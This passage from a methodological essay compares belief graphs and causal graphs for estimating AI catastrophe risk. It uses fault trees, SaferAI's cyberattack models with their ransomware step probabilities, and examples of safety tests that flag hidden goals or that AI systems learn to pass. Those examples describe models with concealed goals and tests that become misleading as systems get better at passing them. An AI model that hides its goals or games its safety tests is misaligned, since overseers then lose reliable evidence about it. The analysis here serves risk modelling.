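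Someone who wanted causal arrows could add a common cause, like atmospheric pressure in the example of the storm and the barometer. It might be "how hard it is to produce intelligence by any process", with arrows to both human evolution and AI. This would avoid the false causal claims, but reading the arrows as causal would not help anyone choose an action, because nobody can change how hard intelligence is to produce in general.

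Claims about what is technically possible raise a similar problem. MTAIR's "hard paths hypothesis" is that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence. No law or research programme can alter whether this is true, though research can change what people believe about it. Cottier and Shah make the related point that the more workable approaches researchers come up with, the more evidence there is that current machine learning techniques scale to human level. A causal arrow from the research to that scaling hypothesis would imply that the researchers were making the hypothesis true.

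A causal graph can still include the hypothesis as a root node, since the facts about what is possible affect what developers manage to build. But the graph can't represent why anyone holds a particular credence in the hypothesis. When a hypothesis has no track record, people argue mostly about those reasons.

Only part of the debate about AI risk is of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks several debates down into their points of disagreement. One of these is whether past success with countermeasures is evidence about risks that allow no second chance, which is a question about an analogy. But the study found that disagreements about existential risk are mostly about causes and predictions. Analogies and technical possibilities are therefore a good reason to use a belief graph for part of the debate, but a weaker reason to use one for all of it.

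### Estimating what an approach would accomplish

The main objection to relying on a belief graph comes from MTAIR's own aims. The introduction that disclaims causal arrows also expresses the hope that a finished model could estimate the probability of "a given approach successfully preventing a catastrophe". It suggests using the model to think about how the payoff from investing in an alignment strategy would change if hardware progress sped up. Conditioning is enough to account for learning that hardware progress has sped up, but investing is an action, so estimating its payoff requires estimating the effects of an intervention. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* likewise describes the outputs as a way to analyse the effect of earlier parts of the model and to guide decisions.

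The example above shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a grant would raise the chance of a working method from 50% to 60%. If the last row of the table describes causal effects, and the grant changes nothing else, the probability of catastrophe falls from 18% to 15.4%.

But a different situation could produce the same row. Suppose that alignment has a 60% chance of being easy, and that the probability of catastrophe is 5.2% if it is easy and 37.2% if it is hard, whether or not researchers find a working method. Without the grant, they find one in five-sixths of the easy cases and in none of the hard ones. The chance of a working method is again 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is again 5.2% with a method and 30.8% without one. With the grant, researchers find a method in every easy case, which raises the chance of a method to 60% but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 18%. A funder cannot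 tell which situation applies from a belief graph with only the original credences.

Parts of MTAIR's model do look causal. One section covers iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to build aligned systems in stages, with each generation helping people to supervise the next. There, investment affects the year the research becomes good enough, which the model compares with the year HLMI arrives. If the research is in time and the method is sound and competitive, the resulting AI will accept correction, which lowers the risk of misalignment. A funder could follow the model's arrows from a grant to its effects. However, the team described its modelling of safety research, which is the part a funder would most need, as much less finished than the rest, and was often unclear about how a research agenda related to particular causes of risk.

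A decision analyst can reply with the same workaround as for the barometer, by adding a node for the grant and asking experts how likely catastrophe would be with and without it. Analysts in Howard and Matheson's tradition already treat choices as special. Druzdzel and Simon call decision nodes "a clear exception" to the view that arrows have nothing to do with causation. Arrows into a decision node show what the person knows when choosing, and arrows out show what the choice changes.

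Researchers already collect estimates of this kind. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years under two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Even without a graph, comparing the two sets of answers gives an estimate of how much those efforts would reduce the harm.

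However, the reply requires several things, first a separate estimate for every action of interest. The mitigation scenario in the 2026 study combines many measures, so the comparison doesn't show what any one of them would achieve. If ten policies might reinforce or undermine each other, there are 1,024 combinations to consider, far too many to ask experts about one by one.

The experts must also understand that the question is about an intervention. Someone who imagines strict AI laws may picture a world in which a serious accident has already frightened governments into passing them. Their answer would then reflect the accident as well as the laws. The same problem affects conditional forecasting trees, in which each forecast assumes that some earlier event has happened.

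Most importantly, somebody has to know what the action would do. No expert knows the effects of a research programme on HLMI nearly as well as people know that moving a barometer's needle won't change the weather. A careful procedure can help with part of the problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to reduce overconfidence by having experts make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them, giving a best guess and a confidence interval each time. But the intervals cover only the experts' uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that its structure is wrong.

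A supporter of belief graphs can fairly answer that causal graphs depend on the same experts, and that drawing an arrow doesn't create knowledge about a mechanism. But the two kinds of graph differ when someone asks about an action that nobody planned for. Druzdzel and Simon argue that analysts can leave causation out of the graph as long as they work closely with the person making the decision, who can supply whatever is missing. The MTAIR team hoped to share its model files with people who would enter their own estimates. A user who wanted to evaluate a policy that the team had left out would have to supply its effects or treat the arrows as causal despite the team's warning.

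## The case for modelling the process that leads to harm

A model that analysts can change in one place and rerun helps them predict the effects of a policy its builders didn't plan for. Engineers build such models of reactors and aircraft by describing the physical process part by part. Advocates of causal graphs want a similar model for AI, in which each arrow means that one thing causes another. Analysts could then represent a new law by changing only a few of the probability tables.

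### When a network mirrors causes

In 1993 Druzdzel and Simon proved that a Bayesian network reflects the causal structure of a system if and only if it meets two conditions. Each node together with its parents must describe the variables in one separate mechanism, and each root node must stand for something whose value comes from outside the system.

Their example concerns drunk driving, car accidents and the share of people in accidents who die. With invented numbers and the random terms left out, it looks like this:

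drunk driving = 3

accidents = 10 × drunk driving + 20

mortality = 0.1 × accidents + 1

In this model, 3% of drivers are drunk, there are 50 accidents a day, and 6% of the people in them die. Suppose a law then makes seat belts compulsory. Belts affect what happens to people in a crash, so the analyst changes only the third equation, which gives mortality. Subtracting 2 percentage points, for example, lowers mortality to 4% and leaves the other two figures unchanged.

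Someone could instead have replaced the first equation with the sum of the first and third:

mortality + drunk driving = 0.1 × accidents + 4

The new set of equations has the same solution as the old one. But if the analyst again subtracts 2 from the third equation, the solution becomes 5% drunk drivers, 70 accidents a day and a mortality of 6%. The seat-belt law then seems to increase drunk driving and save no lives. This error arises because the combined equation mixes two mechanisms, so changing one of them requires changes in two places.

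The algebra doesn't show which set of equations is right. Druzdzel and Simon emphasise that whether an equation describes a mechanism is a question of meaning, with no formal test. Choosing the equations therefore requires knowing how seat belts work. If there were reason to think belts also affected how people drive, the analyst would have to change the second equation too.

The proof of the theorem turns a network into equations of this sort. For example, the barometer reads low with probability 0.9 if a storm is coming and 0.2 if not. An equivalent rule is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and make the reading low if the number is at most 0.9 when a storm is coming, or at most 0.2 when it isn't. Every node gets its own rule and random number. Simon had already shown in 1953 how to extract a causal order from a set of equations by solving those with a single unknown, substituting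 the results into the others, and repeating. This procedure recovers the network's arrows when applied to the equations from the network. The arrows are therefore causal exactly when every equation describes a real mechanism and the variables that come first really are set from outside.

Many AI risk graphs would fail one condition or the other. Carlsmith's step from disempowerment to catastrophe fails the first because it depends mostly on a definition. A graph with safety spending as a root node fails the second if companies cut that spending when a rival gets close, because the spending then depends on something inside the system that the graph leaves out.

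There is also a practical argument for thinking in causes. Druzdzel and Simon cite evidence that people tend to read conditional probabilities causally even when not asked to. In one case they describe, an expert noticed that two variables in a draft model were not independent in the way the graph implied, which led the expert to recognise an intermediate step missing from the model.

### Early process models of AI catastrophe

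*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) diagrams the process for one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. The AI becomes far more intelligent than humans, gains the means to dominate the world, and uses them to cause a global catastrophe.

Most of the model is a fault tree, a type of diagram common in nuclear safety. It puts the bad outcome at the top and uses AND and OR gates below to show which combinations of events would produce it. Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen. Three concern the AI's power: self-improvement to superintelligence is possible, somebody creates a seed AI, and containment fails. The others concern its behaviour: humans fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

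Arrows in the diagram link possible interventions to the tree, while the lines within the tree have no arrowheads. For example, boards that review risky research have a separate arrow to each way of building a seed AI, because they might have more influence over a large dedicated project than over an AI that emerges from a network such as the internet. This improves on asking experts how likely catastrophe would be with and without review boards, because an expert has only to judge how the boards would affect each type of project. The tree's gates are then used to calculate the effect on the probability of catastrophe.

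Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were also unsure of the logic in places. One part of the tree covers safety measures taken before an AI starts improving itself and measures taken while it does so, and the gate joining them is labelled "AND/OR?". Catastrophe requires both sets of measures to fail if either is enough for safety, but only one to fail if both are needed. If each set has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance that safety fails is 4% in the first case and 36% in the second. Barrett and Baum are similarly inconsistent about containment, writing that it fails if the limits on self-improvement fail or if the resulting superintelligence escapes, and then requiring both in the next sentence.

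A fault tree also requires a system that an analyst can divide into parts. For an electricity grid, the analyst can combine the known failure rates of generators, lines and breakers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that nobody can divide a modern neural network in this way, and that an AI system may fail in ways that nobody has diagrammed. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

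Their framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and other industries. Assessors begin with aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the access it has to the outside world. They trace causal chains from these to harms in society, and record their evidence and assumptions. Instead of exact probabilities, they choose broad bands of likelihood and severity, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the formula that the framework suggests for likelihood:

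P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Bands are an honest way to express such uncertain estimates, but they are too coarse to compare remedies well. If the three factors are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the scenario has a probability of 1 in 2,000. A safeguard that halves the chance of misuse lowers this to 1 in 4,000, which is an excellent result for one safeguard. But if each band covers a factor of ten, both probabilities fall in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so the report card stays the same.

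Some decisions don't require such distinctions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a 2026 workshop with 22 experts, separates the question of whether a risk crosses a threshold from the question of which mitigation works. It concludes that finding out which mitigation works requires accurate causal pathways. A rough total may be enough to answer the threshold question if it is far from the threshold, however the assessor arrived at it.

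### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The organisation SaferAI has gone furthest in quantifying individual pathways to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out its approach, in which models follow the order of events or causes. The paper contrasts this with safety cases, which follow the logic of an argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies the approach to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state.

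Each model multiplies four quantities to get the expected damage per year: the number of groups that carry out this kind of attack, the number of attempts each group makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each of up to 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The attack fails if any step fails.

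One model concerns ransomware. A gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing application or device. They steal its files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimated how often this happens without significant help from AI. They began with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. Of these they took 200 to be gangs of the right size, 80 of which attack companies like this. They reckoned that 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt files, and that about 10 of the 32 get in through a software flaw. Each gang makes around 200 attempts a year. The team treated the preparations as certain to succeed and gave these most likely values for the remaining technical steps:

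| Step | What the attackers do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Enter the network | 60% |
| Execution | Run their own code | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Discovery | Find files and other machines | 85% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to those machines | 65% |
| Collection | Gather the files | 90% |
| Command and control | Direct their software from outside | 90% |
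| Exfiltration | Send the files out | 85% |
| Impact | Encrypt files and disable backups | 80% |

These multiply to 6.4%, so ten gangs with 200 attempts each would complete about 128 attacks a year. The most likely share of victims who then pay is 30%. Multiplying best guesses is only a rough check on the model, because Murray and colleagues drew values from whole distributions.

To add AI, they needed to connect these numbers to something measurable, so they chose two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The experts considered how likely a gang with full access to an AI system would be to get through a given step if the system could solve a particular task and all the easier ones.

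Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached gave estimates for the ransomware model above, then revised them after an online workshop. The model required 50 best guesses from each expert, each with a range and a written reason. Since this process takes weeks or months, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. It answered in the roles of five different specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. Each simulation run then took all its values from a single expert, which preserved correlations between estimates.

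Reviewers can at least catch some mistakes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a test in which the team sent an expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and familiar kinds of attack.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. Expected damage was higher still with an AI system able to solve every task in the benchmarks, and that estimate is probably the better guide now that models have improved so much. Neither the number of attacks nor their quality accounted for most of the increase in every model. Among the steps of an attack, AI made the most difference to initial access, execution and impact.

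The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. People and Claude both made estimates for the ransomware model. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

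In the two remaining models, for ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. Claude's explanation was that the tools would get in the way of skilled attackers or mislead them. Some of the reduction, however, came from how Claude expressed uncertainty. The team calculated the mean of a quantity as:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

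Comparing estimates for a world with AI and one without it shows AI's causal effect only if nothing else differs between the two sets of estimates. For example, a baseline of 75 to 500 attempts a year, with 200 most likely, has a mean of 229. An estimator who thinks AI makes no difference might keep 200 as the most likely value but give a range of 150 to 250, which has a mean of 200. AI would then seem to have prevented an eighth of the attempts. Murray and colleagues noticed that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

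### Which links in the cyberattack models are causal

The benchmark score is a root node in these models, with arrows to the attack steps. These arrows represent evidence rather than causation. The score and the success of break-ins both depend on the AI's underlying skill, much as a barometer reading and a storm both depend on air pressure. A developer could raise the score by training the AI on the answers, without making break-ins more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues accordingly define an indicator, such as a benchmark score, as a measurement that "serves as indirect evidence for risk".

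It fails both of Druzdzel and Simon's conditions. Solving a puzzle is not part of the mechanism by which anyone enters a company's network, and the score isn't set from outside, because it depends on how the developer trained the model. This mattered when the experts disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at coding would also help criminals to extract a ransom. Some of them pointed to a change in training. Earlier models learned mainly by predicting large amounts of text, so one that coded well usually negotiated well too. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards success at particular tasks and can produce a strong programmer that writes no more persuasively than before. The same benchmark score would then be weaker evidence that a model could help extract a ransom, although nothing about ransom negotiations had changed.

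The attack steps are mostly causal. A gang has to enter a network before it can spread through it, so a defence that stops one step stops the attack. Suppose a government paid small companies to divide their networks into isolated segments, and this cut the chance of lateral movement from 65% to 20%. Replacing that one number in the table reduces the completed attacks from 128 a year to 39, without any expert having to estimate the subsidy's effect on total damage. In its rationales, Claude also treated segmentation as a barrier that better technical skill does not remove, which suggests that the measure would keep working as AI improves.

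Even here, some steps don't stand for separate mechanisms. In some of the models, the team set reconnaissance to 100%, reasoning that an attack wouldn't begin without it, and let its quality affect the estimates for later steps. To model companies becoming harder to scan from outside, someone would have to adjust those later estimates by hand. Lateral movement may occur several times in one attack, but it has only one estimate. The steps are also not necessarily listed in the order they occur. Murray and colleagues point out that the tables contain enough information to calculate the overall chance of success, but not the chance of one step given that another succeeded.

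The models also leave out the effect of safeguards, which AI companies control directly. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, since determined people have been able to get round safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access. Without this factor, a company can't use the models to decide how much to spend on safeguards. The calculation would be simple. If better safeguards kept half of the attackers from using the system, that half would be back at the baseline.

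### Processes that respond to their own results

The network-segmentation example assumes that the gangs carry on as before, with 200 attempts each, but they might instead attack other companies, or steal files without encrypting them. Murray and colleagues note that Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for both stealing and encrypting files, increasingly just steals them. After police disrupted LockBit, then a leading ransomware service, in February 2024, the number of groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68. A model with a fixed number of gangs couldn't have predicted this increase, whether or not the police action caused it.

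Companies also respond to successful attacks by improving their security, which then reduces successful attacks. The cyberattack models leave this out because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. A network without loops can't contain both an arrow from attacks to security and an arrow back. Druzdzel and Simon acknowledge this limitation. Their equations can describe a price and a demand that depend on each other, since one can solve for both at once. A Bayesian network can't do this, because each of its equations must determine one variable from those that came before.

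Critics of fault trees and similar methods have developed alternatives centred on feedback. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which accidents result from inadequate control. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back, then asks how each control action could be unsafe. An action might be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too short or too long. In Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), the analyst describes the functions that people and machines perform and looks for ways ordinary variation in several of them could combine to cause harm, even if no part breaks.

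In 2026, researchers applied both methods to loss of control over AI. A company's safety team might approve each new version of an AI system using tests that its developers also use to decide what to train next. Over time, the system gets better at passing, and the team becomes more confident and approves releases faster. Even though everyone does their job, passing the tests becomes weaker evidence that the system is safe. An analyst could include "tests are misleading" in a fault tree, but would have to think of it first. Drawing this feedback loop makes the problem easier to find.

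STPA and FRAM do not normally produce probabilities, so neither can replace a causal graph for comparing the effects of two policies. They are more useful for discovering what the graph should contain.

### Adding time to the graph

A causal graph can represent feedback, such as the race between developers in Carlsmith's account, if it has a separate copy of each variable for each period. For example, attacks this year affect security next year, which affects attacks next year, and no arrow points back in time.

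For example, suppose that a new AI tool raises the ransomware gangs' chance of success by 10 percentage points on their 2,000 attempts a year. A model without time predicts 200 extra successful attacks every year, or 800 over four years. Now suppose that defenders learn from the attacks and halve the remaining increase each year. The extra attacks then number 200, 100, 50 and 25, for a total of 375. The numbers are invented, but the graph can represent a policy that the first model couldn't. If companies kept all their break-ins secret, defenders would learn nothing and the total would go back up to 800. On these assumptions, a law that required companies to report break-ins would prevent 425 attacks over the four years.

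Splitting time into periods has drawbacks. For each arrow between periods, the modeller has to estimate how fast people react, which is often harder to judge than how they react. The model also doesn't show any loop that finishes within one period, because a single node contains all of it. With many variables, there are too many tables to fill in, so the modeller instead writes rules for getting from one period to the next and has a computer generate thousands of possible histories, with and without the action in question.

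Forecasts of AI progress need to account for time and feedback, because AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks but would continue smaller-scale research. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

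That number describes the effect of an intervention. The announcement was also evidence, and treating it as evidence can lead to a very different conclusion. Someone who had doubted that any leading company would slow down for safety might reasonably have lowered their estimate of the risk by more than a few days' delay could justify. But another company couldn't use the size of that change to work out what copying the delay would achieve. It would need a model of what happens to AI research in the meantime, and its estimate would be only as good as the model's assumptions about how research speeds up, who else is doing it and how they respond.

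## The case for one graph with both kinds of arrow

The result of a safety test is evidence about a new AI model, and it can also be a cause, since a bad result can stop the model's release. One graph can represent both roles if it has a causal core, which shows how events cause one another, with evidence attached to the core and each arrow labelled as causal or evidential. Most of the work on such graphs comes from automated reasoning, software safety and criminal law, not from the study of AI risk.

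### Why a sprinkler is not evidence of rain

Wet grass is evidence that it rained last night, and a sprinkler makes grass wet. Both rules are sensible, but a computer program that applies them in turn will conclude from the sprinkler being on that the grass is wet, and then that it rained, even though a running sprinkler isn't evidence of rain.

Default rules are rules that usually hold but have exceptions. Pearl (1988), in *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning*, argued that almost all of them belong to one of two groups. Some lead us to expect an effect, such as "fire causes smoke". Others lead us to an explanation, such as "smoke suggests fire". His remedy, which he had presented a year earlier in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning* (1987), was to label every rule as causal or evidential and to label beliefs in the same way. Observed facts are evidential beliefs. A belief is causal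 if every way of reaching it ends with a causal rule. The labels then determine what a program may conclude about Q from a belief in P:

| Belief in P | Causal rule from P to Q | Evidential rule from P to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Causal belief in Q | Evidential belief in Q |
| Causal | Causal belief in Q | No conclusion about Q |

Someone who knows that the sprinkler was on gets a causal belief that the grass is wet. They can then predict wet shoes, but can no longer use the rule for inferring rain from wet grass. If they had instead started by observing wet shoes, their belief that the grass is wet would be evidential, and they might go on to infer rain.

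Listing exceptions to a rule, as in "wet grass suggests rain unless the sprinkler was on", can block correct conclusions, and the list would be endless. Pearl illustrates the first problem with a boy called Joe. If Joe can read, he is probably over seven. If his father is a professor of English, Joe can probably read, but that is no reason to think he is over seven. An exception for professors' sons would prevent this mistake, but it would also block the conclusion that Joe is probably over seven if a test showed that he reads like a ten-year-old.

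Labels alone can't show how strong a cause is. If a car won't start, learning that somebody has removed the spark plugs leaves no reason to suspect the battery, but learning that the plugs are merely old doesn't rule the battery out. Pearl doubted that a system without degrees of belief could handle this difference fully, and recommended Bayesian analysis as the standard for checking such systems.

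A Bayesian network with arrows from rain and sprinkler to wet grass handles explaining away without any special rule. Suppose that rain has probability 0.2 and always wets the grass, that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.3 whatever the weather, and that nothing else wets the grass. Learning only that the sprinkler was on leaves the probability of rain at 0.2. If the sprinkler always wets the grass when it is on, seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain to 0.45, and then learning that the sprinkler was on brings it back to 0.2. If the sprinkler wets the grass only half the time it is on, seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain to 0.63, and then learning that the sprinkler was on lowers it only to 0.33, because the sprinkler may not have wet the grass.

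This raises a doubt about whether evidential arrows are needed. The textbook *Computational Intelligence* (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998) describes two ways to combine causal and evidential reasoning. A programmer can write rules in both directions, or can write only rules from causes to effects and reason backwards from an effect to its possible explanations. A causal Bayesian network takes the second approach, using Bayes' rule in place of evidential rules. For links between a cause and its effect, an evidential label is therefore mainly a convenience for people who think from evidence to conclusion. The label matters more for links that are not causal in either direction.

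### A test that flags a hidden goal

Suppose an AI model has a hidden bad goal with probability 0.2. A test flags the model with probability 0.6 if it has such a goal and 0.05 if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the goal, and the test flags 120 of them. It also flags 40 of the other 800. The credence that a flagged model has the goal is therefore 120 / 160, or 0.75. For an unflagged model, it is 80 / 840, or about 0.1.

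As with a failed deception test, a flag supports the claim that the model has a hidden goal, but the causal arrow runs from the goal to the flag. If someone deletes the flags from the test reports before anyone reads them, the probability that a model has a hidden goal stays at 0.2. Anyone who read a flag before the deletion should still assign a probability of 0.75, since the deletion gives no new information about the model.

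The direction also affects whether the numbers can be reused. The rates of 0.6 and 0.05 describe how the test works, and they may hold for another group of models in which hidden goals are rarer. If only 2% of those models have one, a flag raises the credence to about 0.2. Someone who had recorded the link as "a flag means a 75% chance of a hidden goal" would greatly overestimate the chance in the new group.

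If the company then decides to release every model that the test doesn't flag, it will release 80 models with hidden goals out of the original 1,000. If someone deletes all the flags, it will release 200, even though the deletion doesn't change any model's goals. To predict this, the graph needs an arrow from goal to flag and another from flag to release. A belief graph could have the same arrows, but it wouldn't show which of them can be used to predict the effects of tampering.

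### Patterns from software safety

The flag is an example of what Neil and colleagues call the measurement pattern, and so are the benchmark scores in SaferAI's cyberattack models. After analysing dozens of Bayesian networks, many of them for assessing the safety of software, they found that they could build all of them from five patterns:

| Pattern | What it represents | Example from software |
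|---|---|---|
| Cause and consequence | A process that turns inputs into outputs | A hard problem and a poor supplier lead to more failures |
| Measurement | How a true value and the accuracy of the method produce an estimate | The number of defects and the accuracy of testing determine how many defects testers find |
| Definition | A quality made up of other qualities | Coverage, diversity and resources make up the quality of testing |
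| Induction | An estimate for a new case from similar past cases | A testing firm's record indicates its present competence |
| Reconciliation | Two separate estimates of the same thing | One model predicts the quality of testing from its causes, and another infers it from its parts |

Only the first two are causal. A measurement is an estimate of its cause, while a consequence is a separate thing. An encouraging test result can mean that the software has few defects or that the testing was poor, and the measurement pattern allows for both explanations by giving accuracy its own node. For the AI model, suppose a carelessly run test never flags anything. A pass then lowers the credence in a hidden goal to 0.1 if the company ran the test properly, but leaves it at 0.2 if the company was careless.

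With these patterns, the person building a network decides what kind of link each arrow represents before choosing its direction. Neil and colleagues report that this made their networks better and quicker to build. They had used the patterns for three years, but their evidence is their own experience with engineering projects. They don't claim that the list of patterns is complete for other subjects.

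### Stories and arguments in criminal cases

Criminal investigators, like people who study AI catastrophe, have to reason about events they can't repeat. *Arguments, Stories And Evidence* (2010) describes two approaches to establishing the facts of a case. One is to build arguments from the evidence to the facts, a tradition that goes back to the charts of legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. The other is to construct stories that would causally explain as much of the evidence as possible.

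*Sense-Making Software for Crime Investigation*, by Bex, van den Braak and colleagues, combines both kinds of arrow. A story is a causal network of events. For example, a man buys a gun and shoots someone, and the victim dies. Evidential rules connect the events to what investigators have observed, such as a witness's statement that she saw him buy the gun. Investigators think of possible stories by asking what would explain the known facts, then use arguments to support or attack each event. An AI scenario could take the same form. The story might be that a developer cuts its tests short and releases a model with a hidden goal, and the model then steals money. Leaked emails would support the first event, and bank records would support the last.

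This arrangement largely avoids the sprinkler mistake because it allows few chains that mix the two kinds of rule. In *Information Graphs and Their Use for Bayesian Network Graph Construction*, Wieten, Bex and colleagues allow more mixing and turn the result into the structure of a Bayesian network. An analyst first labels each link in an argument. The procedure then makes a single node for each claim and its denial together, keeps the direction of every causal arrow and reverses every evidential one. So "a hidden goal causes a flag" and "a flag is evidence of a hidden goal" produce the same arrow, from goal to flag.

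The graph also represents exceptions as arrows. Suppose someone objects to the evidence because a bug makes the test flag any model. The bug is another possible cause of the flag, so it gets its own arrow to the flag. If the bug is independent of a model's goals and accounts for all the false alarms, finding it lowers the credence in a hidden goal from 0.75 back to 0.2.

The procedure doesn't supply probabilities, but it does restrict them. If two causes, A and B, are competing explanations of an effect E, their probabilities must satisfy:

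P(E | both) × P(E | neither) ≤ P(E | only A) × P(E | only B)

When this inequality is strict and the causes are otherwise independent, anyone who knows that E happened should become less confident in B after learning that A is true. Analysts can use the inequality to check the numbers experts give them.

Wieten and colleagues tried the procedure on part of the Sacco and Vanzetti case. A court convicted the two men of killing a payroll guard during a 1920 robbery in Massachusetts. Two police officers testified that Sacco had tried to put a hand under his overcoat during his arrest. The prosecution inferred that he meant to draw a gun and escape, and from this that he knew he had committed a crime. Sacco said he carried the gun to shoot rabbits and because he was a night watchman. Joseph Kadane and David Schum had already charted these arguments and built a Bayesian network from them by hand.

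The procedure produced a network with largely the same structure. It produced the same network when Wieten and colleagues relabelled some causal links as evidential and reversed them, so analysts can state a link in whichever direction seems natural. This is encouraging, but the test covered only part of one case, and the same team designed the procedure and chose the labels. The procedure can also produce loops or false independences, so someone still has to check the network by hand.

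One difference between the two networks would matter for an intervention. In the network from the procedure, arrows run from Sacco's innocent reasons for carrying a gun to his intention to draw it. In Kadane and Schum's network, no arrows run from the innocent reasons to that intention. Instead, arrows run from his intention to use the gun on the officers to the innocent reasons. If the arrows are causal, removing the innocent reasons could make Sacco less likely to reach under his coat in the first network but not in the second. Wieten and colleagues conclude that the two networks support similar inferences from the evidence, which is a less demanding test than agreement about interventions.

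Their conditions for an evidential rule may also be too strict for AI risk. They suggest accepting "smoke is evidence of fire" because fire is the usual cause of smoke, but rejecting "smoke is evidence of a smoke machine". In the group where only 2% of models have hidden goals, most flags are false alarms, so a hidden goal isn't the usual cause of a flag. Yet a flag raises the credence in a hidden goal about tenfold. A safety team would want that link in its graph, and could include it as a causal arrow from goal to flag.

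### How consistently people label arrows

All of this depends on people choosing the right labels. Pearl wrote that people consistently recognise the difference between the two kinds of rule. An experiment by van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues, in *Representing narrative and testimonial knowledge in sense-making software for crime analysis*, partly supports his claim. The participants were 14 law students and 13 PhD students with law degrees.

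The 27 participants first saw pairs of statements joined by an arrow and wrote down what the arrow meant. For an arrow from "T drops a glass" to "the glass is broken", 23 gave a causal or explanatory label. When the arrow was reversed, 23 gave an evidential label. They had more trouble with arrows from an event to a witness's testimony about it. Only 15 took these to mean that the event explained the testimony, and some read the arrow backwards, so that the testimony was evidence for the event.

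The scoring may have made the answers look more consistent than they were. Van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues explain in a longer report, *Representing causal knowledge in sense-making software for crime analysis* (2008), that many participants wrote the Dutch word *dus* ("so"). The researchers counted it as explanatory when it joined two events in a story, but as evidential when it joined a testimony to an event. They had a reason, since "so" can introduce either an effect or a conclusion, but this scoring means that the researchers, not the participants, made the distinction in those answers.

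In the second part, participants chose between the two directions. On average they preferred the explanatory direction for 7.5 of 12 links between events in a story, and the evidential direction for 9.2 of 12 links between testimony and events. The averages hide large differences:

| Link | Direction the researchers expected | Participants who chose it, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Witness saw N take the bike; N stole the bike | Evidential | 25 |
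| P shoots at J; J is hit in the head | Explanatory | 22 |
| Coroner reports a head wound; J was hit in the head | Evidential | 12 |
| P owns a gun; P shoots at J | Explanatory | 8 |

The coroner's report is evidence in the same way as a witness's statement, but participants treated it differently because they considered a coroner more reliable and saw the report as proof. They apparently chose the arrow's direction partly by how certain the link was, which has nothing to do with whether it is causal. Something similar may explain the result for the gun, since owning one is a weak explanation for shooting someone.

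Risk analysts could easily make the same mistake. A team might label a link as causal because it is confident in it, and label a speculative mechanism as merely evidential. They would do better to ask, for each arrow, what would happen to the second claim if someone changed the first from outside and altered nothing else. The experiment didn't test whether people can answer that question consistently. Its participants only read diagrams that others had drawn, and none of the diagrams concerned AI. Methods that automatically extract graphs from text can also confuse the two kinds of link, because a word like "so" doesn't show which kind the writer meant.

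### Correlations, definitions and analogies

Two labels don't cover every link. In Pearl's example from *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, my neighbour's roof gets wet whenever mine does, and my roof gets wet if I hose it, but it doesn't follow that hosing my roof will wet my neighbour's. The wetness of the two roofs is correlated because rain wets both, and neither roof wets the other.

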